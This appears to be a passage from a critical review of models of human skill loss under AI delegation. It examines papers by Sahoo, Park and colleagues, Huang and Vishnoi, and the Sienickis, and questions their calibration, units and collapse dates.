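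| Airline pilots | 38% over 240 months | 0.002 a month | about 2% |

The curve has to fit because it has one adjustable number and only one observation to match, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. They put the spread of the rates at a factor of 25, but this compares a rate per session with a rate per month. In the same unit, the doctors' rate is about 43 times the pilots'. The pilots' 38 percent is the share who failed basic awareness tasks in a simulator, not the share of ability each pilot lost.

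Park and colleagues' main test uses mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use standing in for delegation. The model explains 95 percent of the variation in 102 scores with three parameters, but that count leaves out the starting level it also needs for each country. Much of the variation is between countries that started at different levels. Internet use rose almost everywhere in this period, along with many other things that affect schools. They accept that the fit doesn't show causation, and call the 0.85 threshold a hypothesis.

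*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) uses an uncalibrated model with two equations. In one, a person's skill grows with practice and decays with delegation. In the other, delegation increases when the AI does better than the person. If delegation is fixed, skill settles at a single level. If delegation responds to performance, the person ends up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and full delegation. In the standard example, the AI's skill is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the person's skill also starts at 0.5. A person who starts by delegating 30 percent of tasks ends with full skill, while one who starts at 40 percent ends with none. The threshold is one third, and it is lower when the AI is better.

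The paper says its model is meant to show qualitative behaviour, and it describes how to estimate the parameters by counting the tasks people delegate, giving them occasional tasks without AI, and testing the AI alone on the same tasks. The agency could do this with its existing records and a few planted errors. It is also easy to test the model's prediction that people who start on opposite sides of the line will move apart.

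In all three models, reliance lowers skill and lower skill raises reliance. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) also includes an atrophy term, and adds that the loss of skill may stay hidden as long as tasks remain familiar. This agreement is weak evidence about real institutions because each modeller assumed the loss of skill.

### Symbols without measurements

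The October 2026 essay *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, uses notation more cautiously. It writes human agency as a number from 0 to 1, and defines a gap between AI's capability and society's capacity to control it:

gap = AI capability − control capacity

The Sienickis then state that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that the gap is "conceptual shorthand" unless someone defines both in the same unit. They add that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may still have some margin. They decline to estimate a probability of extinction.

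This avoids Sahoo's errors, since the essay gives no date to quote. It also means that no observation could show whether the gap is narrowing or widening. The notation is harmless as a list of questions to ask, but the subtraction can't be taken literally because the quantities have no common unit.

### What remains of Sahoo's result

The loop is plausible and the short-run experiments point in its direction. Whether it produces a collapse is an open question, because that depends on the inflow Sahoo left out. David and Brachet use a standard equation for experience that includes one:

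experience this year = λ × experience last year + new experience

Here λ is the share of their experience that people retain. Suppose the agency's reviewers retain 92 percent a year, which matches Sahoo's δ, and AI takes over half of the cases they used to learn from. Their experience then falls towards half its old level and levels off. If AI takes over 80 percent of the cases, their experience falls towards a fifth. The rate of forgetting affects how fast experience falls, but the level it falls to depends only on the share of cases people still handle. If managers respond to falling experience by delegating more to AI, that share shrinks further and experience can collapse.

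Even with this correction, the dates are unreliable. Suppose recovery becomes infeasible when experience drops below 0.3 of its old level, and AI takes 80 percent of the cases. At 8 percent forgetting a year, the reviewers fall below that level after about 25 years. At the 2.8 percent from Sahoo's budget figures, it takes about 73 years. At 3 percent a month, the lower of the two shipyard figures in the blog post, it takes about 6 years.

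Sahoo's claim that ordinary safeguards can only delay the outcome also fails, because the equation has no inflow and so allows no other result. The advice to keep people deliberating on some decisions holds up better. In the repaired version, deliberation keeps adding new experience, and it would help whichever rate is right.

The best argument for publishing the model despite these faults is that its equations made them easy to find. A reader can see at once that the equation leaves out recruitment, but could miss the same omission in a paragraph saying that capacity erodes until recovery is infeasible. Sahoo also lists things that someone could start measuring now, such as how long policy experts stay in their jobs and how often people challenge an AI's recommendation, and asks for 30 years of data from at least ten institutions. Sahoo acknowledges in the appendix that the literature-based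 estimates are very uncertain.

That case would be stronger if Sahoo had labelled the two rates as guesses instead of supporting the 8 percent with seven citations. The paper could have kept the loop, stated a threshold and reported the share of decisions people must keep to stay above it. Instead, the main text gives a quotable figure of "15 to 20 years", and the warning about the parameters is in the last part of the appendix.
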